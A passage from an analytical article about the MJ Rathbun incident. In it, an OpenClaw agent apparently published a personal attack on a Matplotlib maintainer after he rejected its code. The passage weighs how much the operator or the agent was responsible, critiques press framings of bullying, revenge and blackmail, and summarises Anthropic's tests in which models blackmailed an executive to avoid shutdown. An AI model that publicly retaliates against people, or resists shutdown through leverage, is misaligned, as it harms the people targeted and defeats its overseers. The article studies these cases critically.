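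Shambaugh listed the operator's anonymity, the half-hearted apology, the lack of logs and the six days of silence as evidence that a person directed the attack. The operator could send the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. Possible motives include curiosity, ideology, publicity at a time when OpenClaw was in the news, and money, since there was a RATHBUN coin and Rathbun had professed an interest in earning cryptocurrency. However, no evidence connects the operator to the coin, and nobody could have counted on a dispute over a few microseconds becoming world news.

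Several of these facts can support either side. Shambaugh cited the operator's confession as evidence of autonomy and its lateness as evidence against autonomy. These facts are all consistent with an operator who did not order the attack, found out about it soon afterwards, and waited to see what would happen.

The case for a human impostor rests mostly on base rates. No agent was known to have done this before, and Shambaugh cited an early Tsinghua University study that attributed 54% of the activity on Moltbook to humans posing as bots. A Slashdot reader who runs such agents dismissed the study's method. Even if the figure is right, it comes from a site where people enjoyed pretending to be bots, so it doesn't carry over to an account that spent days submitting small fixes to chemistry software. For that account, 5% seems a fair estimate of the chance that a human was posing as the agent.

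These estimates come from one man, the target of the attack, and he didn't show how he arrived at them. He had already written "autonomously" in the summary of his first post, before any of the forensic evidence existed. His estimates still deserve some weight, because he knew the material better than any reporter and published the evidence against his own view. They leave a one-in-four chance that a person was behind the attack, so Russell claimed more certainty than the victim did when he stated flatly that no human gave the order.

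### Whether the answer matters

Shambaugh thought people cared too much about this question. In his second post he called it "a distinction with little difference" whether a few bad actors were steering swarms of agents or poorly supervised agents were rewriting their own goals. In his third he argued that both possibilities were bad. If somebody told the agent to retaliate, then a tool exists that makes harassment easy and untraceable, and if nobody did, then software chose to attack a person who stood in its way. He later added that an agent that can drift into such behaviour by accident must be easy to push into it on purpose.

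Much of this holds for someone in Shambaugh's position whether or not a person told the agent to write the post. The accusations are the same, a future employer finds the same page, and answering it takes just as many hours. His proposals, which include labels for AI agents, ways to trace them to their owners, and liability for operators, would help in both cases.

Whether a person told the agent to write the post can matter even to the victim. Shambaugh wrote that he was well prepared because he knew the author was an AI agent, and so didn't read the rant as the work of an obsessive human who might wish him physical harm. If a person had ordered it, he would have been partly wrong to feel reassured. Who was behind an attack also affects how likely it is to be repeated and whether an apology from the agent means anything.

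Shambaugh had called the agent's behaviour misaligned, but if the operator ordered the attack, the agent did what its user wanted. That would be misuse of a tool, and it would not be evidence of what agents do when left alone. The remedies differ too. Requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes anything would have stopped an attack that nobody wanted, but it would not stop an operator who wanted the attack and was willing to approve it.

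Shambaugh replied that even with a human in charge, the agent was "more than willing" to carry out the attack, whereas ChatGPT and Claude would refuse such a request made through their websites. A commenter called ag responded that nobody would have phrased it as a request for a hit piece. They would have asked for an emotional response arguing against discrimination, which sounds respectable. The commenter also thought the AI community benefits from blurring the line between what users intend and what models generate, because deliberate misconduct can then pass for an innocent error.

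The agent could have published the same 1,100 words on the same website under three different sets of instructions.

In the first case, the operator types, "Write a post attacking the maintainer who closed your request." The operator is responsible for the result. Daniel Feenberg, in a comment on Schneier's blog, compared AI to a typewriter, which cannot take responsibility for anything, and the comparison fits this case well. The AI company may have to explain why its model didn't refuse. The post shows only one thing about AI, that a model will follow an order of this kind.

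In the second case, nobody mentions Shambaugh to the agent, but the operator has given it a standing instruction to push back when humans bully it and told it to blog often and stop asking for permission. The typewriter comparison no longer fits, because the agent picks the target. A commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post compared this to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it, which fits better. The operator didn't choose the victim but could have foreseen that there might be one, and remains the person most responsible. Whoever wrote and distributed the instructions is also responsible, though less so. Their share is larger if they encouraged people to delete the cautious instructions.

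In the comment that Shambaugh quoted, the agent defended its operator by writing that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. This is wrong, because the operator could have required approval for every post and could have switched the agent off at any time, as eventually happened.

In the third case, the agent has the default soul document and a request to fix bugs, and it writes the attack anyway. The operator would still be responsible for giving unsupervised software the means to publish. One Slashdot reader compared this to keeping a dog, whose owner is responsible if it bites someone, even if nobody told it to. But the operator would have had much less warning, and more of the blame would fall on the companies that trained the model and the developers who connected it to the internet with so few checks.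 This is the only case in which the post would be strong evidence that an ordinary agent may attack people without encouragement.

If the operator's account and the published file are both accurate, the attack on Shambaugh was closest to the second case. How close depends on who added the line "Don't stand down" to the file. If the operator did, the agent attacked under an instruction to resist people who got in its way. If the agent picked the line up on Moltbook and added it itself, the incident comes closer to the third case and is more interesting to researchers. The operator would be only slightly less to blame, because under the default file the agent is supposed to tell its user about any such change, and the operator had told it to stop asking.

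## Bullying: the Wall Street Journal's word and its critics

The Wall Street Journal published its article before the operator came forward, so the reporters, Sam Schechner and Georgia Wells, had neither the soul document nor the operator's denial. The headline was "When AI Bots Start Bullying Humans, Even Silicon Valley Gets Rattled". The incident involved one bot and one human, but the headline used the plural for both, and "start" implied that more would follow.

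### What the Journal reported

The article most likely appeared on Friday 13 February. Schechner and Wells wrote that Shambaugh had learned of the attack on "Wednesday morning" and that other events had happened "this week". The headline of The Australian's *Bot Shocks with Post Accusing Human of Hypocrisy and Prejudice* (2026), dated 14 February, closely follows the Journal's opening sentence. News Corp owns both papers, so this was probably the Journal's article, or a version of it, under a new title. The line beneath the title called the incident "online aggression".

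MishTalk reproduced about 730 words of the Journal's text, and the word "bullying" appears only in the headline. In the body, the reporters wrote of a "screed" and of "AI aggression". They said that Shambaugh, an engineer in Denver, woke to find that a bot had accused him of hypocrisy and prejudice because he had turned down a few lines of code. They reported that the bot apologized several hours later for being "inappropriate and personal", and that on its website it professed a "relentless drive" to fix software. They acknowledged that it wasn't clear who, "if anyone", had given the bot its mission, or why it had become aggressive.

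Schechner and Wells presented the incident as part of "a rising wave of warnings" about AI, many of them from people inside the industry. Some OpenAI staff feared that users would form unhealthy attachments to a version of ChatGPT that produced erotica. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, was resigning over the company's plan to show ads, and her colleague Hieu Pham wrote that he finally felt the "existential threat" of AI. Vahid Kazemi, who had recently left Elon Musk's xAI, expected layoffs among software engineers. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who tries to teach morals to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, worried that change could come too suddenly for society's checks to respond.

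Most of these concerns have little to do with Shambaugh. The harm from advertising in a chatbot doesn't depend on MJ Rathbun, and a rejected pull request is a poor example of AI replacing programmers. Askell's concern about speed is more relevant, since Shambaugh also thought society was unprepared for such agents.

Shambaugh told the Journal that the risk of rogue AIs threatening or blackmailing people was no longer theoretical. "Right now this is a baby version," he said, and called it "incredibly concerning for the future". He was warning mainly about later agents, and saw the attack on him as a small example of what he feared.

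### Intent, repetition and power

Researchers who study bullying mostly follow the Norwegian psychologist Dan Olweus, who began investigating it in schools in the 1970s. By his definition, bullies hurt someone deliberately and repeatedly, and have more power than their victims, who therefore find it hard to defend themselves. His definition excludes accidents, single outbursts and quarrels between equals.

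Intent is the hardest of Olweus's criteria to establish here. If the operator ordered the attack, which Shambaugh thought 20% likely, then a person probably meant to hurt him. If nobody ordered it, the question is whether a language model can intend harm. The agent looked up Shambaugh's record, wrote about him by name, and put the link where he and his colleagues would see it, so the post was certainly not an accident. It can be called purposeful in the way that a chess program's moves are, without supposing that the program wants anything. Olweus had in mind someone who understands that the victim will suffer and goes ahead anyway. There is no good evidence that Rathbun had this understanding, because the combative language in its work log is also machine-written text.

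The case for repetition is weak. The agent published two hostile posts and a hostile comment, but all three came out of one dispute and appeared on the same date or nearly so. Shambaugh noted that it made no other attacks after apologising. It had planned to watch his reaction and document further incidents, so for a few hours more attacks looked likely. That would be enough under some definitions, such as the one the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for young people, which also covers aggression that is "highly likely to be repeated". After the apology, the agent's conduct no longer fitted that description.

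Some cyberbullying researchers argue that a single post can count as repeated harm because it stays online and new readers keep finding it. The hit piece did stay online, but by that standard nearly every unkind article on the web would count as repeated harm, so requiring repetition would rule out very little.

Shambaugh had more power than the agent on GitHub, where he could close its pull request. The hit piece was an outsider's complaint against a "gatekeeper". Shambaugh was also unusually hard to hurt. He wrote that he had removed his personal information from data brokers, frozen his credit reports and already experimented with coding agents on his own machine. He had time to write a long reply the same day, and most newspapers then told the story from his side.

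The agent had different advantages. Shambaugh described it as "untraceable, unaccountable" and easy to duplicate, and nobody could embarrass it or wear it out. Someone with less time and knowledge than he had might have been unable to answer it. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. The risk to less prepared people is a good reason to worry about other victims, but it doesn't show that Shambaugh was the weaker party.

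A commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post, who signed as Miss Kitty, described something much closer to what Olweus meant by bullying. She wrote that a stalker had programmed 300 bots with her personal information to insult her, and that she had just deleted a social media page because she could not keep up with them. Her account is unconfirmed, but if it is true, a person wanted to hurt her, the attacks kept coming, and she had no practical defence.

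By the research definition, then, nobody has shown that Rathbun bullied Shambaugh. The everyday verb is looser. Bullying people into something means intimidating them until they give way, and one attempt is enough. Shambaugh used the word in this sense when he wrote that an AI had tried to "bully its way into your software". The agent commented under the closed pull request that his prejudice was hurting the project, which fits that description reasonably well. The Journal's headline has bots "bullying humans" without mentioning anything the bots were trying to get, which sounds more like cruelty than pressure.

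### Gizmodo: a mind that wants to hurt

Gizmodo found the headline "a little on the apocalyptic side". It objected mainly that a reader could reasonably conclude that the agent had cognition or even sentience, and wanted to hurt people. It also objected that about half of the article was about Anthropic's AI safety work. Gizmodo said that Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in venture capital funding and that it benefits from being seen as humanity's protector against its own product. It advised readers to assume for now that any story making an AI sound sentient, malevolent or "uncannily autonomous" might be exaggerated.

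The complaint about a mind fits the headline better than the more guarded text below it. But Schechner and Wells did little to help readers picture anything other than an angry machine. In the text that MishTalk reproduced, they never mentioned OpenClaw or explained that a person has to install such an agent and connect it to the internet. They wrote only that agents "can be programmed in a number of ways".

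Some of the comments on MishTalk's post suggest that this mattered. One reader asked when the bot would launch the nukes, and another joked that Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was composing a reply. A third, John CB, said he didn't understand how the program had been able to write a blog or on whose initiative it had done so. The jokes are poor evidence of the Journal's influence, because these readers had also seen MishTalk's own description of the bot as "infuriated". John CB's confusion is better evidence, because the article should have explained how the program was able to write a blog.

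It is hard to write about agents without using verbs meant for people. Gizmodo itself wrote that the hit piece "feigns outrage", although only something with a mind can feign. In August, Ahmed (2026) asked in *‘Going rogue’*, a column for Fortune, whether it was time to stop talking about faulty AI models "as if they are people". A commenter on Shambaugh's second post was blunter, telling him that he was fighting with a piece of software and that there was "NO ONE THERE". Another commenter, Mons, replied that this was the point of the post, since the damage can be real even when there is nobody behind the computer.

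Gizmodo's figure for Anthropic's share of the article looks too high. Of the 730 words on MishTalk, about 90 are about Anthropic, all on Askell, compared with about 165 on the incident and 160 on OpenAI. MishTalk's version is incomplete, since it lacks a sentence on Anthropic's blackmail tests that Gizmodo quoted. But for Anthropic to fill half the article, the missing part would have to be some 550 words long and entirely about Anthropic. Gizmodo may have been counting everything about the dangers of AI, which makes up more than half.

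Gizmodo also dismissed the blackmail tests as "little sci-fi horror stories that function as commercials for the company". It added that no version of Claude that did such things had been released, so the tests served to show that Anthropic was protecting the public. This description is misleading. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, pointed out that the tests covered 16 leading models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* likewise states that the behaviour was not specific to Claude. Anthropic may well have gained publicity from the results, but that is not a reason to think them false.

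Gizmodo's strongest claim was that "an individual careless person" was to blame, which agrees with what the operator admitted at about the same time. However, Gizmodo presented the careless person as the alternative to "incipient evil inside the machine", and by the operator's account neither fully explains what happened. The person was careless, but the agent then picked its own target, which it could do without being evil.

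### The Internet Governance Project: whose view of autonomy?

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, saw the article as part of a public relations campaign by an AI developer, and pointed to the large picture of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in the middle of the page. In its view, Schechner and Wells were passing on interpretations supplied by Amodei and "the AI Safety crowd".

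The Project argued that safety researchers have to find evidence of danger or they have wasted their time, much as doctoral students in statistics-based fields have to find a significant correlation. It said that a finding that advanced models are just large computing systems that people build and manage would never make the front page. The Project had reviewed some of the laboratories' experiments and reported that the evidence of autonomy disappeared once the instructions were known. It said the instructions were highly specialised, often with conflicting objectives, and the tests were designed to produce the behaviour.

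This may be a fair criticism of some laboratory studies, but it doesn't fit the incident. The story came from Shambaugh, who published it on his blog before the Journal wrote about it and then gave the paper an interview. That first post already compared the attack with Anthropic's blackmail tests, so the reporters didn't need Amodei to suggest the connection. The Journal's choice of photograph doesn't show where its information came from.

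The Project had a stronger case against the rest of the article. Kazemi, Pham and Askell had all worked for AI companies, and the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, whom the reporters also quoted, ran an AI business. In the text on MishTalk, the only second opinion from outside the industry on how capable the technology is comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and its report supported the same conclusion.

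The Project ended its critique with a list of questions for anyone who claims to have found machine autonomy. In several of them, the Project assumes that the incident took place in a laboratory.

| The Project's question | What public pages showed by 15 February | What the operator's statement added |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI application and version was it? | An OpenClaw agent; the model was unknown | The operator switched between several companies' models |
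| Was the software community real or simulated? | Real: the pull request was on Matplotlib's GitHub page | — |
| Did a person prompt it to submit code? | Unknown | Yes, in general terms: find bugs, fix them, open pull requests |
| Did anyone set out to test its reaction to a rejection? | No sign of it | A "social experiment", but on whether an agent could contribute |
| Where was the attack, and could anyone read it? | On the agent's public website | — |
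| Did people give it rules for its blog posts? | A template for posts was on the site | Instructions to blog often about its work |
| Did people tell it to react angrily? | Unknown | The operator denied it; the soul document had "Don't stand down" |
| Was Shambaugh part of the experiment, and did he know that the code came from an AI? | He was a volunteer maintainer, and he closed the request because an AI had sent it | — |

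The questions about the simulation, the blog and Shambaugh's role would have taken a few minutes to answer. Shambaugh's first post linked to the pull request, and Willison had printed the full address of the hit piece on 12 February, three days before the Project asked where it was. The Project also asked what connected Shambaugh to Anthropic. The only known connection is that he had tried Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

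One of the Project's questions was whether "the humans in the lab" had brought Shambaugh into their experiment without his permission or knowledge. There was no lab, but the question still applied to the operator's "social experiment", because the volunteers who had to deal with the agent's code had not agreed to take part in it.

The request for the agent's instructions was fair, because neither Shambaugh nor the Journal had seen them. The operator partly met it a few days later by providing the soul document and the statement. The soul document did contain conflicting instructions, as the Project would have expected. But if the operator's account is true, nobody told the agent to write about Shambaugh, so it still acted with some autonomy.

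The Project proposed renaming AI safety research "software liability research". Researchers would study how flaws in particular applications cause harm and how to divide the costs among, for example, the maker of a self-driving car, the developer of its model and the driver. Shambaugh called within days for operators to be held liable, so he and the Project agreed more on what to do than on how to describe the problem. A commenter on Schneier's blog, BCS, wanted the law to treat AI as a tool like a car or a gun, and expected dozens or even hundreds of people to go to prison before this was settled.

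The Project regards the search for autonomy as a distraction from liability, but the two are hard to separate in this case. An operator who ordered the attack would owe Shambaugh more than one who neglected the agent, and a court would have to find out how far the agent had acted alone to know which had happened.

### Defamation, harassment and a dog off the leash

Defamation is a narrower charge than bullying because it requires a false statement of fact, communicated to other people, that damages someone's reputation. One publication is enough, regardless of which side is stronger. Much of the hit piece consisted of guesses about Shambaugh's feelings, and American courts often treat such guesses as opinion. Shambaugh later told Weiss that the untrue parts were not materially defaming.

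A public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is hard to apply when a machine composed the statement. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discussed a libel suit that the activist Robby Starbuck brought against Google over statements generated by its AI tools, and described Starbuck's theory for proving malice as "sensational". It is unclear whether Shambaugh would count as a public figure, though he was much better known after the attack than before it.

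MIT Technology Review used the word harassment in its 5 March article, which also circulated through the aggregator Verity News as *Online harassment is entering its AI era*. Harassment is unwanted conduct that frightens, distresses or humiliates the person it is aimed at. Using the word seems to avoid the question of what the agent wanted, since it describes what happens to the target.

Laws differ on whether harassment requires intent. Britain's Equality Act, a discrimination law, counts conduct as harassment if it has the "purpose or effect" of violating someone's dignity, so the effect alone can be enough. In Colorado, where Shambaugh lives, the crime of harassment requires an intent to harass, annoy or alarm. Researchers also use the word in both ways. The Cyberbullying Research Center lists harassment and cyberbullying together among the harms that people could commit with generative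 AI, which treats the software as a tool that someone uses. Matias (2026), who linked to Shambaugh's post in November while looking for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, expected "both unintentional & directed harassment" to become more common.

So harassment, unlike bullying in Olweus's sense, can be unintentional. The word "harassment" still fits this case imperfectly. It usually suggests a campaign, and a British criminal court would require conduct on at least two occasions. It also suggests distress, but Shambaugh found the idea of fledgling agents getting angry "funny, almost endearing", and he was more worried about other people than about himself. The harm he reported was to his reputation among the commenters who believed the agent.

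"Personal attack" fits what is known without requiring a campaign, a distressed victim or a finding about the operator. The AI Incident Database used the more cautious "personalized critical blog post", but that could also describe a harsh but fair review. "Harassment" is more useful for describing the wider danger, which includes operators who deliberately send out a hundred agents as well as those who fail to monitor one.

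In the MIT Technology Review article, the philosopher Seth Lazar compared such agents to dogs off the leash. The comparison shifts attention from the agent's motives to the owner's decision. People can disagree about what goes on in a dog's mind and still agree that a badly trained one should be leashed in a public park. For an agent, the leash could be a rule that a person must approve anything it publishes. Curtis, a commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post who was building an agent of that kind, wrote that his system would have held the hit piece in a queue as a draft.

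The comparison works less well for finding the owner. When a dog bites a stranger in a park, its owner is usually nearby, and the dog may have a tag on its collar. Rathbun had a name, a website and a GitHub account, but none of them led to its operator, who let it run for six more days.

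## Revenge, pressure and blackmail: what motive the reports gave the agent

Many reports also gave a motive for the agent's attack on Shambaugh, variously revenge, pressure or blackmail. Revenge is a response to a past wrong and can succeed even if nothing changes afterwards, whereas pressure succeeds only if it changes a future decision. Blackmail is a kind of pressure in which someone makes a demand and threatens harm unless the target meets it, usually by revealing something the target wants to keep hidden.

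Suppose a maintainer refuses someone's code. If the contributor insults him online and leaves the project, that is revenge. If the contributor posts the same insults to make him reconsider, that is pressure. A private message threatening to publish them on Friday unless he merges the code would be blackmail. One post can be both revenge and pressure, and only the writer's aims distinguish the two. Blackmail is easier to check because the target has to receive a threat.

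### Who used which word

In India, the newspaper Kerala Kaumudi put revenge in the headline of its report on Russell's remarks, *Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer*. The headline is in quotation marks, but in the passage that the paper quoted, Russell spoke of one AI system that had smeared one man "in revenge". The paper itself seems to have generalized from that system to artificial intelligence as a whole. It also wrote that AI insulted the developer "with a sense of revenge", which is a claim about how the agent felt.

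Slashdot presented the incident as apparent blackmail.

Shambaugh mostly described pressure. In the summary of his first post, he wrote that the agent had tried to "shame me into accepting its changes". Willison used stronger language the same day, when he contrasted the attack with unwanted thank-you messages that AI agents had earlier sent to well-known programmers. He wrote that those agents had not been using public attacks "to coerce someone into approving their PRs". Coercion leaves the target little choice, but Shambaugh was free to leave the pull request closed, and he did. By his fourth post, Shambaugh was also writing of "retaliation", which is closer to revenge.

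He used the word blackmail as a warning about other agents and other victims. In the post's summary he raised concerns about agents in general "executing blackmail threats", and his examples are questions about what might happen to somebody else, or to him if he "actually did have dirt" that an AI could use. He never wrote that the agent had blackmailed him, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that it had, because later in the post he described laboratory tests in which AI models had resorted to blackmail, added that "this is no longer a theoretical threat", and went straight on to his own case.

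### Looking for a threat on GitHub

The agent opened the pull request with a dry technical note, which Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves. The note described the change and gave two results from Shambaugh's benchmarks in the original issue, a saving of 24% for one kind of input and 36% for another. When the agent later compared "my 36% speedup" with Shambaugh's 25%, it was apparently using his own measurement, and it left out the 24% result, which was lower than his.

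After Shambaugh closed the request, the agent posted the comment linking to the hit piece. "Judge the code, not the coder" is a demand, but the comment contains no threat. The deleted first version seems to have differed only in its address. Shambaugh took part in the discussion and was thinking about blackmail from the first day, yet neither he nor anyone else has reported a conditional threat, either on GitHub or in private.

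The order of events also counts against blackmail. A blackmailer's power comes from holding something back, but the agent published everything before it contacted Shambaugh, so he could not have prevented publication by merging the code.

The closest thing to a threat is at the end of Rathbun's log, where the agent planned to consider appealing to the other maintainers and to document future incidents. It is ordinary for a disappointed contributor to appeal to a maintainer's colleagues and keep a record of rejections. But the log was public, so Shambaugh could read it as a warning that more posts would follow unless he gave in. The plans amount to blackmail only if documenting incidents meant publishing more personal attacks. That is possible after the first attack, but the agent never told Shambaugh it would publish more unless he gave in.

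### Revenge or pressure?

The agent's wording in its log fits revenge. It called its post "scathing" and a "takedown", filed it under "Counterattack", and drew the lesson "Don't accept discrimination quietly". It also listed making the post "a permanent public record" as an achievement. That would be an odd goal if the agent wanted to pressure its target, because pressure works better when the target can stop the harm by giving in.

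In the hit piece, the agent asks readers whether "we" are going to let "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" decide who may contribute, which concerns future contributions as well as one pull request. The agent was asking open-source projects to admit AI contributors, so Shambaugh describes only part of the campaign when he calls it an attempt to get its changes accepted. He seems to have recognised the wider aim at the time. In his reply on GitHub, he asked AI agents not to lobby the maintainers about their AI policy, and said that contributors who disagreed with a decision should first ask for an explanation.

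The agent's later actions do little to show whether its motive was revenge or pressure. After the apology, it took its code to other projects, and there is no report that it appealed to Matplotlib's other maintainers. A person might stop there either because they were satisfied with their revenge or because they saw that the pressure had failed.

The text supports both motives, and "retaliated" is probably the fairest of the common verbs. It can mean simply that one hostile act was a response to another, without implying anger, as when a government responds to foreign tariffs with its own. "Revenge" is harder to use this way because it suggests someone who feels wronged.

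### Anthropic's blackmail tests

The coverage usually compares the hit piece to the laboratory tests that Shambaugh mentioned. Anthropic described the first of these tests in its 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4. In a fictional scenario, the model could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* cited the report's figure of 84% of runs.

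Later that year, in *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic also tested other companies' models. A model was again working through a company's email when it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. To close off milder responses, the researchers told the model that the company's other decision makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds. The model could accept the shutdown or look for another way to prevent it, most obviously by using the affair as leverage. The researchers counted a reply as blackmail only if another model judged it an attempt and an automatic search confirmed the email address and found threatening words.

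According to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek's R1 in 79%. VentureBeat put the range for leading companies' models at 65% to 96%. Newer models had replaced most of these by the time of the attack on Shambaugh, so the rates are a poor guide to whichever model was running MJ Rathbun.

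Anthropic cautioned that this was not typical or likely behaviour for its own models, or for most others, as people then used them. It called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, as Shambaugh noted. Blackmail became less common, but did not disappear, when the researchers gave the replacement system the same goals as the model it was replacing. Anthropic also reported that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the idea that the models were only playing along with an obvious story, although a model's statement about what it believes is also generated text.

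Rathbun's situation had little in common with the one in Anthropic's tests. Nobody was about to shut the agent down. Shambaugh had rejected one small contribution, and the agent had plenty of other projects to work on. It held no secret about him, and it had milder options, such as asking him to reconsider. The models in the tests sent a private threat to a fictional executive, while Rathbun published an accusation against a real person.

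The evidence differs too. Anthropic's researchers knew every word the models received, and they could run the same scenario many times, changing one detail to see what happened. The attack on Shambaugh happened once, and the public knows the agent's instructions only from an anonymous operator. But it is better evidence in one respect, because as far as anyone knows, nobody designed the situation to produce an attack.

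Benjamin Wright, a co-author of the study, told VentureBeat that agentic misalignment is when models "independently choose harmful actions to achieve their goals". Whether Rathbun's post meets this definition depends on how the operator was involved and whether the post served any goal. Blackmail was an effective way to avoid the shutdown in the tests, but insulting a volunteer in public is a poor way to get code merged.

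### "The Rise of the Bratty Machines"

Among writers with large audiences, Elizabeth Spiers went furthest in describing the agent as angry. Her late-February New York Times column, "The Rise of the Bratty Machines", argued for limits on AI agents. She described Rathbun as "not happy" about the rejection, and wrote of its "bratty wrath" and of the harm that agents can do "when artificial intelligence agents become angry". Shambaugh told her that "it was like an angry toddler throwing a tantrum", except that this toddler had "full command of the English language".

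The danger, she argued, is that agents go in unexpected directions because they don't understand context or know how to handle conflicting instructions. She compared them with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the *Space Odyssey* series. HAL is instructed to tell the truth but also to withhold information from the astronauts, and it resolves the conflict by killing them. Her explanation has little to do with anger, and HAL isn't furious with the crew, so the comparison undermines her description of a tantrum. It fits the soul document better, since that file contained instructions both to push back and to behave decently.

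Her other examples also involve misunderstanding. A Wired writer's OpenClaw assistant tried to order several single servings of guacamole to his house, and later tried to trick him into giving up his phone with a series of scam emails. In a popular video, a user asked several AI models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The models recommended walking, which would have left the car at home.

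Spiers told readers that an OpenClaw agent has to keep rereading its soul document to know how to behave. She then stated that Rathbun had added the instruction "Don't stand down" itself, which nobody has established. The claim matters to her argument because an agent that writes its own combative rules looks much more like it has a temper than one following its owner's rule.

She blamed the wider problem on what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a practice they should reject because nothing bad has happened yet. In a note, Spiers gave the best-known example, the space shuttle Challenger, whose rubber seals had a known flaw but held on earlier flights before they failed. The idea fits the operator's habits fairly well. If the agent had been answering comments and publishing posts for days without trouble, checking its drafts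 would have seemed less necessary each day. The idea fits OpenClaw as a whole less well, because the software had been popular for only a few weeks and people were already warning about it.

Spiers ended her column with Shambaugh's fear that one person with a thousand bots could compile files on people, mixing true information with false, for an employer's chatbot to find. She granted that humans had written some of the posts on Moltbook, but thought this didn't matter when judging what such agents could do.

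When Spiers reprinted the column in her newsletter, she added a note to the sentence saying the agent "endeavored" to ruin Shambaugh's reputation. "I assume everyone gets that the bots don't have emotions or motives," she wrote, explaining that they endeavour only in the sense of predicting the next piece of text. Her newsletter readers may well have understood this, but newspaper readers read about the agent's wrath without the note. The headline in Kerala Kaumudi suggests that some people do think bots have emotions or motives.

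The Times had also covered the story on its technology podcast, Hard Fork, in the 20 February episode *The Pentagon vs. Anthropic + An A.I. Agent Slandered Me + Hot Mess Express* (2026), with Shambaugh as a guest. The paper does not appear to have run a news report of its own. One website's summary of the episode described several agents, rather than one, "beginning to take retaliatory actions against humans".

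### Should reporters give software a motive?

Motive words can help people predict what a machine will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. A chess player facing a computer does best to assume it wants to win, because working out its next move from the code would take far too long. Similarly, a maintainer who thinks of an agent that "it may retaliate" can be ready for a hostile post when he closes its pull request, whatever goes on inside the model.

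Anyone who took "Fight back" as the sign of a grudge would have wrongly predicted more attacks, since people who want revenge seldom give up easily. Instead the agent apologised, and the operator says it did so after a single remark about acting more professionally.

Motive words are also brief, and some of the alternatives are very poor. On 16 February, somebody used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to critique the metaphors in Shambaugh's first post. The critique replaced "wrote an angry hit piece" with 25 words about "high-frequency negative sentiment words" and the "'conflict' parameters" in the agent's prompt. This was a guess, because the operator had not yet published the soul document, which contains no such parameters, but the technical language made it look like a finding. A reporter can avoid both the motive word and the jargon by writing that the agent published a hostile post after Shambaugh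 closed its pull request. The incident's title, shown on the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026), does roughly this. It describes the post as "accusatory", uses "after" for the connection, and leaves out the motive.

The main objection to motive words is that they imply feelings. Jeff, a commenter on Shambaugh's fourth post, worried that people were treating the agent too much like a person. He wrote that it had no feelings to hurt and was responding as it had seen others respond on the internet. But a child who takes something without understanding the rules has a motive without being wicked, and TechnoCat, a commenter on the third post, thought an agent's aims could be "entirely mis-aligned" in the same way.

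Motive words can also draw attention away from the operator. In a statement on the agent's blog, which Shambaugh quoted, the operator wrote, "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to post a takedown. The word "decided" makes the operator sound like a bewildered onlooker, though the operator would have known why the software published the post without review. A commenter on Schneier's blog, Rontea, likewise wrote of a system that could "independently decide to retaliate" and asked for better ways to monitor agents, without mentioning the person running this one.

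The Gemini critique includes a more practical version of the objection, that people who call the agent a bully may try to shame or punish it when they should be restricting its access to the web. This is sensible advice for operators, but reproaching an agent may still have an effect, because whatever people write to it becomes part of the text the model works from. Shambaugh's patient reply on GitHub addressed the agent directly, offering it grace and hoping for the same in return. Either that reply or the operator's message about professionalism could have led to the apology.

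### A familiar kind of post

Rathbun could also have written the post without holding a grudge. A language model learns to predict text from human writing, including many complaints by programmers about rejected code. Its developers then train it to follow instructions and play the roles users assign. By the operator's account, Rathbun was assigned the role of a brilliant programmer who doesn't back down, with a standing instruction to blog about its work. After a maintainer closed its pull request because it was an AI agent, an indignant post about gatekeepers was a likely continuation.

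The hit piece reads like a typical example of its genre. It has the one-line paragraph "Let that sink in", a guess at what the other side was really thinking, a claim that the dispute is about something much larger, and the last line "I know where I stand." The apology that followed is also a familiar kind of post. Shambaugh came close to this explanation when he paraphrased the soul document as an instruction to "go and act out this role" and added that the agent did.

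An agent that is acting out a role can still have aims, and it can do harm if it has a working website. This agent looked up Shambaugh's record, noticed that its link was broken and repaired it, so it was plainly aiming to publish a post that people could find. The disagreement is over whether it also had an aim beyond the post, such as getting the pull request merged or humiliating the maintainer.

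Researchers could help distinguish these motives by repeating the same rejection many times and, in half of the runs, telling the model that another maintainer had since merged the code and opened the project to AI agents. The attacks should mostly stop in those runs if the model was trying to change those decisions, but a model seeking revenge would still have a reason to attack the maintainer who rejected its code.

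Telling revenge from role-play is harder, because the role may be that of someone taking revenge. One test would keep the rejection but remove the role by deleting the combative lines and the order to blog. If the agent was only playing a role, the hostility should largely vanish. A model with a more settled aim of hurting the maintainer should find other ways to do it, perhaps by writing harsh reviews of his code.

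The agent's files would also have helped, because they were its only memory between sessions. A grudge could hardly have outlasted a session unless the agent had written it down and read it again. It did write down a list of plans in *Two Hours of War*. If it had returned to that list after apologising and continued its campaign against Shambaugh, the case for a lasting motive would be much stronger. As far as anyone has reported, the only plan it kept to was to go on contributing code.

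## Ars Technica's invented quotations and other errors in the coverage

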